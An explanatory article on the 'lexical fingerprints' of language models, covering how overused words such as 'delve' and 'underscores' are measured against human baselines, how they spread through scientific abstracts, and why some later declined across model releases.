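# The rise and decline of lexical fingerprints across successive language model releases

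## What a lexical fingerprint is and why a word count can fall

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use certain words far more often than people do. The best-known example in English is "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) found that "delves" rose from about 0.2 occurrences per million words of biomedical abstracts in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to about 14 per million by early 2024. Newer models have largely stopped overusing the word. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gave eighteen models 112 everyday writing tasks, from emails to workplace chat, and found that the median model used "delve" no more often than human writers do, though the same models still used the em dash many times more often than people.

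A model's lexical fingerprint is the set of words and phrases that it uses markedly more or less often than human writers or other models do. It includes marker words, sometimes called "tells", which models overuse and researchers count as signs of model use. It also includes phrases that a model avoids. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka describes ChatGPT removing the phrase "in order to" from drafts. She also compared texts about diabetes and found that ChatGPT used "glucose" where Google's Gemini preferred "blood sugar".

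Fingerprints belong to particular models, which come in families and releases. A family is one developer's line (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini), and a release is one dated version within it. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) found that fingerprints cluster within families and differ between them. A product's name doesn't reliably identify the release behind it. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) records that the Chinese company Xiaomi launched a model on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it with a less repetitive version under the same name. Anyone who collected text from that service before and after the change, and recorded only the name, would have mixed output from two models.

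### Baselines and measures

Calling a word overused requires a human baseline, which is the rate at which people use the word in comparable text written without a model. That text usually predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Comparable text is hard to choose. A medical paper has to repeat its technical terms, so Wu and colleagues want a baseline of prose with a similar purpose and audience. Country and field may matter too. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) estimates AI use in scientific papers twice, once with a baseline pooled over all authors and once with a separate baseline for each country and field. The study also runs both versions on papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, where any sizeable estimate of AI use has to be an error.

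Roongta and colleagues took their baseline for emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, and their baseline for social posts from a collection of tweets. Neither contained em dashes at a measurable rate. The researchers warn that part of the gap between people and models may therefore reflect typography and the age of the archives.

The simplest measure is uses per million words. Pew Research Center counts uses per 10,000 words of web text, and one use per 10,000 equals 100 per million. With either measure, a single document that repeats a word ten times adds ten to the count. Counting the share of documents that contain the word at least once avoids this. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) used this method on 15.1 million abstracts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They drew a straight line through each word's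 frequency in 2021 and 2022, extended it to 2024, and compared the expected share *q* with the observed share *p*. They call words far above their line "excess vocabulary", after the term "excess deaths" in epidemiology.

The comparison can be a ratio, *p*/*q*, which suits rare words, or a gap, *p* − *q*, which suits common ones. A word that goes from 0.1% of abstracts to 1% has a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.9 percentage points. One that goes from 50% to 60% has a ratio of only 1.2 but a gap of 10 percentage points. When the ratio compares a model's output with human text, it can be enormous because the human rate in the denominator is close to zero. Paech and colleagues had Google's open model Gemma 3 12B write 2,000 pieces of fiction and found the name "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as in their human text. The model does overuse the name, but the exact ratio depends on how often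 "Elara" happened to appear in the human sample.

Even for one word in one database, the figures vary with the method. Juzek and Ward's rates for "delves" imply a rise of about 68 times, while Kobak and colleagues report a ratio of 28. Juzek and Ward count uses of the word and compare them with 2020, while Kobak and colleagues count abstracts containing it and compare them with a projected trend. The two studies also cover different stretches of 2024. Almost all of the words that Juzek and Ward singled out were already rising before ChatGPT, and for a rising word a projected trend gives a higher baseline than a fixed earlier year, and so a smaller ratio.

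A rise in frequency alone does not make a word a marker. "Omicron" rose sharply in the same abstracts because of the COVID-19 variant. "Mash" rose tenfold for no reason that Juzek and Ward could see, but ChatGPT is not known to overuse it. They kept a word only if ChatGPT-3.5 also used it significantly more in abstracts it generated than human authors did in theirs. Of 50 words with unexplained rises, 21 met this criterion.

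### How a model comes by its words

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, repeatedly adjusting it to predict the next word. The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives. Its word frequencies should be fairly close to those of its training text.

Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Earlier models wrote some of those examples, so a verbal habit can pass from one release to another. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model to the raters' choices and use it to score new answers. The score serves as a reward signal, so a high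 score makes similar answers more likely. If raters even slightly prefer answers that contain a certain word, the model can learn to use that word much more than any of them would.

The later stages of training seem to have the larger effect. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* describes an experiment in which researchers prompted models with extracts from television scripts, academic articles and other genres, then compared the results with human text. The differences in grammar, vocabulary and style were largest for models with post-training. The experiment treats post-training as a single stage, so it does not show how much SFT and preference training each contribute.

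### What a corpus count adds up

Much of the evidence about changing fingerprints comes from published text, and published text is a mixture. People wrote some of it alone and some with a model, and they often edited what the model gave them. For any one word, four quantities fix the rate that a researcher will observe:

**observed rate = (1 − *s*)*h* + *s*·*k*·*m***

Here *s* is the share of text written with a model, *h* is the word's rate in human writing, *m* is its rate in the model's writing, and *k* is the fraction of the model's uses that survive editing. If the rates are uses per million words, *s* is a share of all words; if they are based on document counts, *s* is a share of documents, and *h* and *m* are the chances that a document of each kind contains the word.

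Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) used the same mixture, without *k*, in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, a study of peer reviews at AI conferences. They modelled the reviews as a blend (1 − α)*P* + α*Q*, where *P* represents human reviews, *Q* represents generated ones and α is the generated fraction. They estimated *P* from older reviews and *Q* from reviews that a language model wrote when given the reviewers' instructions. They then chose the α that made the reviews under study most probable.

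An invented example shows how editing affects such a calculation. Suppose people use a word once per million words, a model uses it twenty times per million, and 15% of text is unedited model output. The observed rate is then 0.85 + 3 = 3.85 per million. Now suppose the model's share of text doubles.

| Invented case | *h* | *m* | *s* | *k* | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 20 | 0.15 | 1 | 3.85 |
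| Model use doubles, nothing else changes | 1 | 20 | 0.30 | 1 | 6.70 |
| Model use doubles, and a new release uses the word less | 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.90 |
| Model use doubles, and authors delete four uses in five | 1 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 1.90 |

In the last two rows, the count halves while model use doubles. The model has changed in only one of them, yet the corpus is the same in both, so nobody could tell from the count alone which had happened. More text would not help, because *k* and *m* enter only as a product. Tracking more words would not help either, because each word has its own *k* and *m*.

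A researcher who still assumed *m* = 20 and no editing would estimate a model share of just under 5% from the rate of 1.9, when the true share is 30%. Kobak and colleagues present their estimate of model use as a lower bound, partly because some authors may notice and remove the telltale words.

Researchers have already disagreed over this ambiguity. "Delve" began to decline in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv in spring 2024. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) attributed the decline to authors who had learned to avoid the word (a lower *k*), while another research group attributed it to OpenAI's release of GPT-4o (a lower *m*). Dates can help decide between such explanations, since a new release cannot explain a decline that came before it. A cleaner method is to give successive releases the same task and count the words in their raw answers, which measures *m* before anyone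 edits the text.

Users can tell a model in advance to avoid a word, which doesn't fit neatly under either letter. Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing" when revising abstracts, and the words became rarer but didn't disappear. It makes most sense to count such instructions under *k*, because the release itself stays the same.

Rearranging the identity as *h* + *s*(*km* − *h*) shows that growing model use raises the count only while *km* is above *h*. Once a model uses a word less often than people do, each additional user pulls the count further below the human baseline. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, a study for the marketing agency Graphite, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already used well-known tells 29% less often than human writers.

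### Switching models and changing speech

So far *m* has stood for a single model, but people use several, and each family has its own share, survival rate and word rate. The term *s*·*k*·*m* becomes a sum over families, and the total can fall because users move from one family to another. In the invented example, suppose the release with *m* = 20 never changes and nobody edits anything, but a rival family uses the word at the human rate of 1. If the rival supplies about 84% of the model-written text, the observed rate is again 1.9.

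In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from the GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude families rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, then looked for the blend of human and model text that best matched the word frequencies in real abstracts. Every model they tested strongly favoured "furthermore" except GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from August 2025. In real abstracts the word rose sharply and then returned to about its old trend, and they suggest that GPT-5 nano or models like it may have gained users. The count does not show whether those users came from an older GPT release or from another family, and the method has trouble when two models write alike. The October update of Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) also reports that Claude's word choice has moved closer to human writing while GPT's has moved further away.

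The human rate can change too. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found words typical of ChatGPT spreading in unscripted podcasts, where a chatbot is unlikely to have written the sentences. If *h* in the invented example rose from 1 to 2 after the new release, the observed rate would rise from 1.9 to 2.6. A researcher who kept *h* at its old value would conclude that models were now involved in 53% of the text, when the true share was 30%. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish people picking up these words from direct model use, though they expect the first effect to be much smaller and slower. Some people may also stop using words they used before. Alex Mahadevan, a media-literacy specialist who has always liked the em dash, told the Reuters Institute that each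 one now makes him wonder whether readers will suspect AI.

### Why the model's own rate might change

Suppose that raw answers from successive releases show a real fall in *m*. There are three candidate explanations.

Suppression is when a developer deliberately reduces a known habit through training data, rewards or standing instructions. Paech and colleagues showed this is possible by building a training method that acts at the point where a model is about to begin an unwanted phrase. The method makes the habitual continuation less likely and several alternatives more likely. If a story was about to name a character Elara, for example, the alternatives might be Nadia or Freya. On Gemma 3 12B, the method removed between 83% and 92% of the listed patterns and lowered writing quality by no more than about 1%.

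User feedback could also make a word's count fall, without anyone at the company drawing up a list of words to avoid. Once people recognise a word as a mark of AI text, they may give lower ratings to answers that contain it, and preference training will then make the next release use it less. Juzek and Ward raised this possibility in 2024. A developer who reads complaints about a word and then trains against it is still suppressing it, even though users prompted the change.

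Drift is an unintended change caused by new data or training methods. To improve a model's reasoning, a developer might replace the example answers used in fine-tuning, and the model might lose an old verbal habit or acquire a new one as a result. More than one of these processes can act on the same release, and they can affect different words.

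## How marker words rose in scientific abstracts

Scientific abstracts are the best record of how marker words spread. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, adds more than a million dated abstracts a year and includes records from decades before ChatGPT. Vocabulary in any such collection changes as topics come and go, so researchers need a way to distinguish new writing habits from changes in topic. Kobak and colleagues try to do this with their excess-vocabulary method, which uses no samples of language model output.

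### Projecting the words of 2024

Kobak and colleagues projected each word's 2021–2022 trend to 2024, skipping 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected it. With *p* as the observed share of abstracts and *q* as the expected one, the exact formula is

***q*(2024) = *p*(2022) + 2 × max{*p*(2022) − *p*(2021), 0}**

A word that rose from 2.0% of abstracts to 2.1% therefore has an expected share of 2.3%. One that fell from 2.1% to 2.0% stays at 2.0%, because the formula treats any decline as zero. This choice is cautious because a continued decline would have made the human baseline in 2024 lower and the excess larger.

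The main analysis covered 26,657 words that appeared in more than one abstract in 10,000 in both 2023 and 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many, and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. Common words had modest ratios but large gaps between observed and expected frequency. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected from its trend, and "crucial" in 3.7 points more. The rise of "potential" involved far more papers than the rise of "delves" did, though few readers would take "potential" for a sign of ChatGPT.

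Two years is a short period for estimating a trend, but studies with longer baselines find the same kind of change. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, fitted their trend lines to data from 2018 to 2022 and found that almost all of the earlier study's marker words were also more common in 2025 abstracts. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) used pre-ChatGPT abstracts from 2000 to 2022 and found 122 excess style words in a field with little connection to medicine.

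### Pandemic nouns and ChatGPT verbs

Kobak and colleagues ran the same calculation for every year from 2013 to see whether 2024 was unusual. In 2015 "ebola" reached 9.9 times its expected frequency, and in 2017 "zika" reached 40 times. But from 2013 until 2019 no word exceeded its expected frequency by more than one percentage point. During the pandemic, words such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown" reached more than 1,000 times their expected frequency, with gaps of up to 6 percentage points.

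The researchers counted the words that passed a fixed threshold for the ratio or the gap in each year. The count reached 190 in 2021, the pandemic's peak, and 454 in 2024. Counting forms such as "delve" and "delves" as one word lowers these totals to 180 and 343.

They also sorted all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "notably", without seeing each word's year. Excess words during the pandemic were almost all content words, and 79% of content words were nouns. In 2024, 379 of the 454 excess words were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

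The difference matters because the method doesn't use a language model, so it can link the words to ChatGPT only by their timing and type. A new disease gives researchers new things to name, but it's hard to think of an event in biomedicine that would make researchers in unrelated fields all start writing "additionally" and "showcasing" within two years. Writing fashions could in principle have changed on their own, but no change of that size had happened in the previous decade.

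### Why 13.5% is a minimum

The study's best-known result is that at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had gone through a language model. The mixture identity from the previous section explains the "at least". If *s* is the share of abstracts written with a model, *h* the word's human rate and *km* its rate in model-assisted abstracts after editing, the excess over the human baseline is

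***p* − *h* = *s*(*km* − *h*) ≤ *s*(1 − *h*) ≤ *s***

The first inequality holds because *km* cannot be more than 1. Even if every model-assisted abstract contained the word, the gap could not exceed their share of all abstracts. The gap of 5.2 points for "potential" therefore implies that at least 5.2% of abstracts were model-assisted.

Let *h* be the expected share of abstracts containing a word. Dividing the gap between the observed share and *h* by 1 − *h* gives a tighter minimum for model use. Holzwarth and colleagues illustrate this with "these", which appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025 against an expected 33%. The gap alone implies that at least 17% of abstracts involved a model. Dividing 0.17 by 0.67 raises that minimum to 25%.

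Kobak and colleagues raised their estimate by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. They built two non-overlapping sets. A computer search produced the first, which had a gap of 13.6 points. It contained 291 style words, each found in fewer than 2% of abstracts. The researchers picked the second by hand, and its gap was 13.4 points with only ten words ("across", "additionally", "comprehensive", "crucial", "enhancing", "exhibited", "insights", "notably", "particularly" and "within"). The average, 13.5%, corresponds to about 200,000 papers a year. For comparison, the words "covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars" together had a gap of 6.9 points in 2021.

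A larger set of marker words doesn't always give a higher minimum estimate of model use. If 60% of human abstracts contain a word from the set, the gap between the observed and expected share of abstracts with such a word can be at most 40% of the true share of model-assisted abstracts, even if every one of those contains a marker word. Holzwarth and colleagues corrected for this and searched whole papers, and they estimated that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of model use by December 2025.

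The inequality is certain to hold only for the true human rate, which nobody can observe after 2022. If authors have started using these words more in their own writing, the projected baseline is too low and the minimum is too high.

*Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version covering abstracts up to June 2024, put the minimum share of abstracts written with the help of language models at about 11%. The estimate rose as more papers appeared. In the final version, it was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined, 25% for the open-access journal *Sensors*, and 41% for computational papers from China.

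These differences may have causes other than how many authors use a model. Native speakers of English may be better at spotting and deleting odd words, which lowers *k* and hides their use of models. Journals that publish quickly also show the effects of a new tool sooner. Kobak and colleagues argue that true use across biomedicine may be closer to the highest figures, because those may come from the groups that disguise their use least. That is plausible, but higher use in those groups would also explain the figures.

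### One word and one abstract

The linguist Mark Liberman questioned the preprint in a July 2024 Language Log post, *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* He pointed out that word use in PubMed often drifts for decades for reasons unrelated to language models. "Explore" had been gaining on "investigate" for about 25 years, and "delve" had been gaining on "explore" since 2009. He also noted that "delve" was still rare, with its forms appearing in 35 of every 100,000 PubMed entries in 2022 and 591 in the first part of 2024. Even if ChatGPT had written all of those 2024 entries, they would make up only 0.59% of the total, far below the 10% that the preprint claimed.

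The first point is a fair warning about any fixed baseline, but slow drift cannot account for most of the change. Liberman himself accepted that none of the older trends explained a 17-fold rise in two years. The second point is correct but doesn't contradict the claim, because the larger figure is based on sets of words, and most of the abstracts counted that way contain no form of "delve".

His counts also show why marker words say little about any one author. At the 2022 rate, about one in seventeen of the 2024 abstracts with a form of "delve" would have contained it anyway. The word is thus a fairly strong clue where it appears, but more than 99% of abstracts don't have it. "Potential" appeared in about 29% of the 2024 entries, but at the 2022 rate nearly nine in ten of those would have had it anyway, so treating it as a sign of model use would lead mostly to false accusations. Kobak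 and colleagues say their analysis cannot identify individual abstracts. It also cannot show whether a model drafted the text or only corrected the grammar.

### Choosing 21 words with ChatGPT's help

Juzek and Ward wanted words they could tie more directly to a model. Using a May 2024 copy of 26.7 million PubMed abstracts, they compared each word's rate per million in 2020 and 2024. About 7,300 words had risen by a statistically significant amount. To find their 50 unexplained rises, they worked down the list from the largest percentage rise. Each judged separately whether science or world events explained a word's rise, and they kept the word if they disagreed.

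The study had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each of 10,000 abstracts from 2020 in a couple of sentences, then write an abstract of about 200 words from each summary. This was a guess at how researchers worked with a chatbot that could not yet take in a whole paper. The model produced 9,953 abstracts on the same subjects as the human ones, so differences in vocabulary were unlikely to come from differences in topic. The 21 "focal words" the study selected are forms of about 14 words, including four forms of "delve" and three of "underscore".

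| Uses per million words | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, 2024 | ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 | 183.17 |
| delve | 0.58 | 8.50 | 19.46 |
| delved | 0.12 | 2.90 | 6.71 |
| delving | 0.12 | 2.38 | 8.72 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 | 163.04 |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 | 60.39 |
| underscoring | 2.70 | 17.17 | 10.06 |

The four forms of "delve" together rose from 1.03 to 28.16 uses per million, about 27 times as many. "Underscores" alone rose by more uses per million than those four forms combined. Ranking words by percentage increase favours rare ones, and none of Kobak and colleagues' ten common words appear on Juzek and Ward's list.

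The last row of the table shows that published abstracts in 2024 used "underscoring" more often than ChatGPT-3.5 did, so no mixture of that model's text with older human writing could produce the observed rate. ChatGPT-3.5 would account for the whole rise in "delves" if it had written about 8% of the text. The same calculation for "underscores" gives an implausible 73%.

Something other than ChatGPT-3.5, as Juzek and Ward prompted it, must have contributed to the rise. Researchers may have asked a model to polish their drafts, which might bring out different words, or they may have used other models. GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI release, used "underscoring" 314 times per million words when it wrote from the same summaries. Some of the rise may also predate ChatGPT. The test is good evidence that a model overuses these words, but it does not show which model produced the ones in published abstracts.

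### Synonyms that rose together

If a model overuses only a few isolated words, those words might be expected to replace their synonyms, with "key" and "essential" becoming rarer as "crucial" becomes more common. Galpin, Anderson and Juzek (2025) tested what they call the replacement hypothesis on 28.8 million PubMed abstracts in *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English*.

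The researchers started from 32 words that earlier studies had linked to language models. Software labelled each word in the abstracts by part of speech, so that "underscore" was counted separately as a verb and as a noun. For each of the 32 words, the researchers looked up synonyms in Merriam-Webster's thesaurus and had GPT-4o mini choose the five that best suited an academic abstract. Then they compared the words' rates of use in 2020 and 2024.

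In most groups, the synonyms rose too. The verb "underscore" rose by 766%, "emphasize" by 181% and "highlight" by 79%. "Surpass" rose by 348% and "outperform" by 103%. The clearest exception was "important", which fell by 23% while "significant", "notable" and "noteworthy" all increased.

Galpin and colleagues also found 72 words that had declined with no obvious cause, but only 13 of them, including "important", were also rarer in abstracts written by GPT-4o mini. Most of the 13 had fluctuated for years, without a sudden change like the jump in "delve".

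They conclude that the new words are mostly additions. Abstracts that would once have only reported a result now also call it crucial or underscore its significance. On this reading, a fingerprint is a preference for certain kinds of statement, and the individual words are interchangeable ways of making them. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) similarly describes the change in Korean abstracts as one of register, or style suited to an occasion.

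If a developer trains a model to avoid "underscore", or an author deletes it, "highlight" or "emphasize" could easily replace it. The count of "underscore" would then fall even though the habit behind it had not changed.

The evidence for this has weaknesses. Galpin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume, rather than prove, that language models caused the shifts. Percentages also don't show how many uses a word gained. "Significant" rose by only 27%, but because it was already common, this added about 256 uses per million words, against about 99 for the verb "underscore". The researchers also asked for synonyms suited to an academic abstract, which left out some of the plainest alternatives. Their five for "showcase" include "demonstrate" and "exhibit" but not "show".

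### Formal words for plain ones

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) studied 37,760 full papers in natural language processing, comparing those from 2020 to 2022 with those from July 2023 to December 2024. They also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from the 2022 papers, mostly from introductions. They used ten prompts, such as a request to polish the text, that colleagues and students said they used on their own drafts.

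| Uses per million words | Papers, 2020–2022 | Papers, mid-2023–2024 | Passages before GPT-3.5 | Same passages after GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use (verb) | 5,280 | 4,675 | 4,396 | 2,934 |
| utilize | 222 | 454 | 257 | 1,906 |
| demonstrate | 313 | 541 | 351 | 954 |
| enhance | 127 | 403 | 198 | 1,306 |
| good | 744 | 587 | 543 | 241 |
| very | 335 | 234 | 231 | 58 |

The model's rewriting and the published literature moved in the same direction. In the rewritten passages, "use" fell by about 1,460 occurrences per million and "utilize" rose by about 1,650, which looks very much like one word replacing the other. "Show" fell from 1,553 to 661 as "demonstrate" rose. So replacement does happen, but mainly between a plain word and a formal one. Galpin and colleagues mostly compared formal words with one another, and those can all rise together as the plain ones decline.

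The rewritten passages also help to separate style from subject matter. About 13% of the shared vocabulary changed significantly between the two periods, but much of that change had nothing to do with how models write. "Prompt" rose more than fivefold because the field had started studying prompts. A phrase about data that might "name or uniquely identify individual people" went from 0.1 to 17.8 uses per million, probably because it comes from a checklist that conferences had introduced. All ten of the adverbs that rose most in the papers, such as "additionally" and "subsequently", were among the 100 adverbs that GPT-3.5's rewriting increased most, but only three of the top ten nouns were among the corresponding 100 nouns.

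"Underscore" is again the exception. It rose from 2.5 to 53.5 uses per million in the papers, a larger proportional increase than any word in the table, yet it was not among the 100 verbs that GPT-3.5 added most. Juzek and Ward's figures show the same mismatch in another field, with a different prompting method. Miletić and Falk note that some authors may have been using GPT-4 or Claude by the end of the study's second period. That would be consistent with the mismatch, but the published papers don't record which model an author used.

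### From abstracts to whole papers

Most of this research relies on abstracts, where authors try hardest to promote their work and may be most tempted to ask a language model for help. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. The researchers tracked 14,484 English words, with grammatical forms merged. They fitted a line to each word's yearly rate and let the slope change after 2022. The slope turned significantly upward for 796 "surge" words, led by "underscore", "emphasize" and "establish". It turned downward for 199, including "good", "show" and "happen", plain words of the kind that GPT-3.5 tended to remove.

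In the computer science, mathematics and physics papers, which came from arXiv, 20 surge words rose from 0.240% of all words in abstracts in 2015 to 0.548% in 2025. In the main text, they rose from 0.110% to 0.254%. At these rates, a 200-word abstract would have contained an average of about half a surge word in 2015 and slightly more than one in 2025. The main text of an 8,000-word paper would have contained about 9 in 2015 and about 20 in 2025.

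Use of the marker words rose by almost the same proportion in abstracts (128%) and bodies (131%), so the increase extends well beyond the abstracts that most studies count. Abstracts used the words about twice as often as bodies throughout the period, including the years before ChatGPT, which suggests that the difference comes from the purpose of abstracts. The increase is probably uneven within the body. In biomedical papers, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of model use about twice as often in discussion passages as in methods passages of equal length.

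Some of these words were already becoming more common before 2022, so language models don't account for all of the increase since 2015. The change in slope is meant to isolate the later increase, but it is based on only three yearly figures after the break. Bekkerman and colleagues also chose words by when their use rose and, unlike Juzek and Ward, did not check each one against a model's output. A word such as "confirm", one of their leading surge words, could have become more common for other reasons.

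Bekkerman and colleagues found that about 7% of the 14,484 ordinary words they tested, or slightly over a thousand, changed trend in frequency. They call the affected vocabulary negligible, but they compare it with a total of tens of millions that counts every distinct string in the papers, including mathematical notation. They have better support for their claim that the variety of words within a paper showed no significant break after 2022 in any of the five disciplines.

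The shifts were largest in computer science, whose researchers adopted language models early, and smallest in mathematics, where formal notation leaves less prose for a model to change. A smaller group of 71 words, including "delve", rose in frequency after 2022 and then dropped, again most sharply in computer science.

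## How "delve" declined in papers while other words rose

"Delve" began to decline in new arXiv abstracts around April 2024, within weeks of the first studies to list words that ChatGPT overuses. Geng and Trotta counted monthly word use in the abstracts of all 1,294,653 papers submitted to arXiv from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "showcasing" peaked between January and March 2024 and then fell, as did "intricate", "realm" and "pivotal". Very few words peaked that early. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also overuses, were still rising at the end of 2024.

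Geng and Trotta attribute the difference to publicity. In March 2024, a study of AI conference reviews by Liang, Izzo and colleagues highlighted six adjectives, including "commendable", "meticulous" and "intricate". In April, a second paper pointed to "pivotal", "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing" in scientific papers. The average frequency of both sets started to fall that month. Geng and Trotta's own April paper, *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024), listed more ordinary words, such as "significant", "crucial" and "enhance". It had 11 citations by January 2025, compared with 87 and 58 for the other two papers.

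On this account, authors kept using language models but changed what they did with the output. Someone who hears that "intricate" is a sign of ChatGPT can delete it, ask for another version, or tell the model to avoid it. Hardly anyone suspects a chatbot because of "significant", so authors have little reason to remove it. Authors are also unlikely to notice when a draft has too few of the words a model avoids, such as "is" and "are", which became more than 10% rarer in arXiv abstracts during 2023 and kept declining.

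The citation counts add little to the argument. Most people who post on arXiv don't follow research on word frequencies, and "delve" isn't among the words that Geng and Trotta list from either of the better-known papers. Its bad reputation must have come from other sources too. Geng and Trotta acknowledge that they have found only a correlation, and they suggest using questionnaires to ask authors.

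Two of the four quantities in the mixture identity are unlikely to explain the fall. The first is *s*, the share of text written with a model. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated this share from word frequencies in 1.1 million preprints and published papers, and found that it rose steadily until their data ended in September 2024, reaching as much as 22% in computer science. The second is *h*, the word's rate in human writing. "Delve" was so rare before ChatGPT that people who stopped using it in their own sentences could have reduced its total use only slightly. The remaining candidates are *k*, the fraction of a model's uses of the word that remain after editing, and *m*, the model's own rate.

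Yearly counts date the peak less precisely. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "delve" was nearly absent from full papers before 2023, reached its highest yearly rate in 2024, and dropped sharply in 2025. This is compatible with a monthly peak in early 2024, because the word was still rising from almost nothing for much of 2023. "Delve" still stood out across 2024 in PubMed, which mostly indexes journal articles that take months to appear. *Delving Into PubMed Records* compared 135 suspected marker words with their frequency in earlier years and found "delve" the most unusual.

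### Abstracts rewritten by eleven models

Geng and colleagues had models rewrite 2,000 abstracts for *Beyond Via*, and the results show whether the models themselves had changed. The original abstracts date from January to October 2022, and the models from late 2022 to December 2025. The researchers list eleven models: three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano), three from the Chinese company DeepSeek, three Gemini models and two Claude models. They gave each model a short prompt that asked it only to revise the sentences, and a long one that told it to act as a professional academic editor and improve the clarity, flow and vocabulary.

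The researchers compared the results with real abstracts up to early 2026, using each word's straight-line trend from 2015 to 2021 as the human baseline. These trends predicted the first ten months of 2022 reasonably well, which is a useful check, but they may not hold for four years.

Newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate", which earlier research had tied to ChatGPT, so even an author who never edits a model's output would now produce fewer of them. Some much plainer words also changed direction. "Together" became clearly rarer in real abstracts and then rose quickly, and Geng and colleagues think this is because older models rarely used the word while newer ones favour it. "This" also fell and then recovered, and "and" has recently risen above its projected trend. The return of "furthermore" to roughly its old trend fits the same pattern, since GPT-5 nano doesn't favour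 the word as the other models do.

These ordinary words are better evidence of a change in models than "delve" is. An author might delete "delve" out of embarrassment, but thousands of authors are unlikely to have deliberately avoided "together" and then started using it again.

Titles changed later than abstracts. When Geng and colleagues asked the models to write titles for the 2,000 abstracts, newer models such as GPT-5 nano and the DeepSeek models tended to use "via" and "beyond". In real arXiv titles, neither word rose well above its projected trend until 2025. "Via" became more common both inside and outside computer science, so a fashion in one field is unlikely to be the cause.

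### Estimating each model's share

Geng and colleagues also used the rewritten abstracts to estimate how much each model contributed to the real ones. For every word they divided the observed frequency by the projected one, then looked for the mixture of human and model text that would best reproduce the ratios:

**observed / projected ≈ η₀ + Σ η*ᵢ* × (*fᵢ* / *f*₀)**

Here η₀ is the human share of the text and η*ᵢ* is the share from model *i* with a particular prompt. The fraction *fᵢ* / *f*₀ is the word's frequency after that model rewrites the abstracts, divided by its frequency in the originals. The equation is the mixture identity for several models, divided by the human rate and assuming that nobody edits the output (*k* = 1).

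The method can separate two models if they favor different words. Suppose an older model uses one word five times as often as people do and a second word at the human rate, while a newer model uses the first word at the human rate and the second four times as often as people do. If abstracts contain the first word 1.8 times as often as projected and the second 1.6 times as often, each model must have supplied 20% of the text, because 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 and 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. If the two models had the same preferences, the method could estimate only their combined share.

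Because real data never fit exactly, the researchers chose the shares that minimized the sum of the squared errors over all the words, with each share between 0 and 1 and all of them adding up to 1. In their main estimate, which used 2,741 fairly common words, the total share of model-written text was close to zero before October 2022, as it should be. After that, the share of text resembling GPT-3.5's output rose and then fell. A second estimate, from 126 function words such as "the" and "of", fluctuated more, probably because the models differ less in how they use these words.

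Editing could also produce this result. If authors in the invented case deleted half of the older model's uses of the first word, the observed ratio would drop from 1.8 to 1.3, and the method would estimate that model's share at 7.5% instead of the true 20%. But the main estimate excluded words that appeared fewer than ten times in the 2,000 abstracts from 2022, which would rule out a word as rare as "delve" was then. Deleting a few notorious words therefore can't have affected the estimate much. The decline in GPT-3.5-like text more likely reflects a change in which models people use.

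It does not show which models they moved to. The later GPT models in the test, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, are small and cheap, as are both Claude models, from the Haiku line. The test omits GPT-4, the full GPT-4o and the full GPT-5. An abstract polished with one of those will count towards whichever tested model it most resembles, perhaps one from another company, so "GPT-3.5-like" is best read as the name of a style.

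### Marker lists that go out of date

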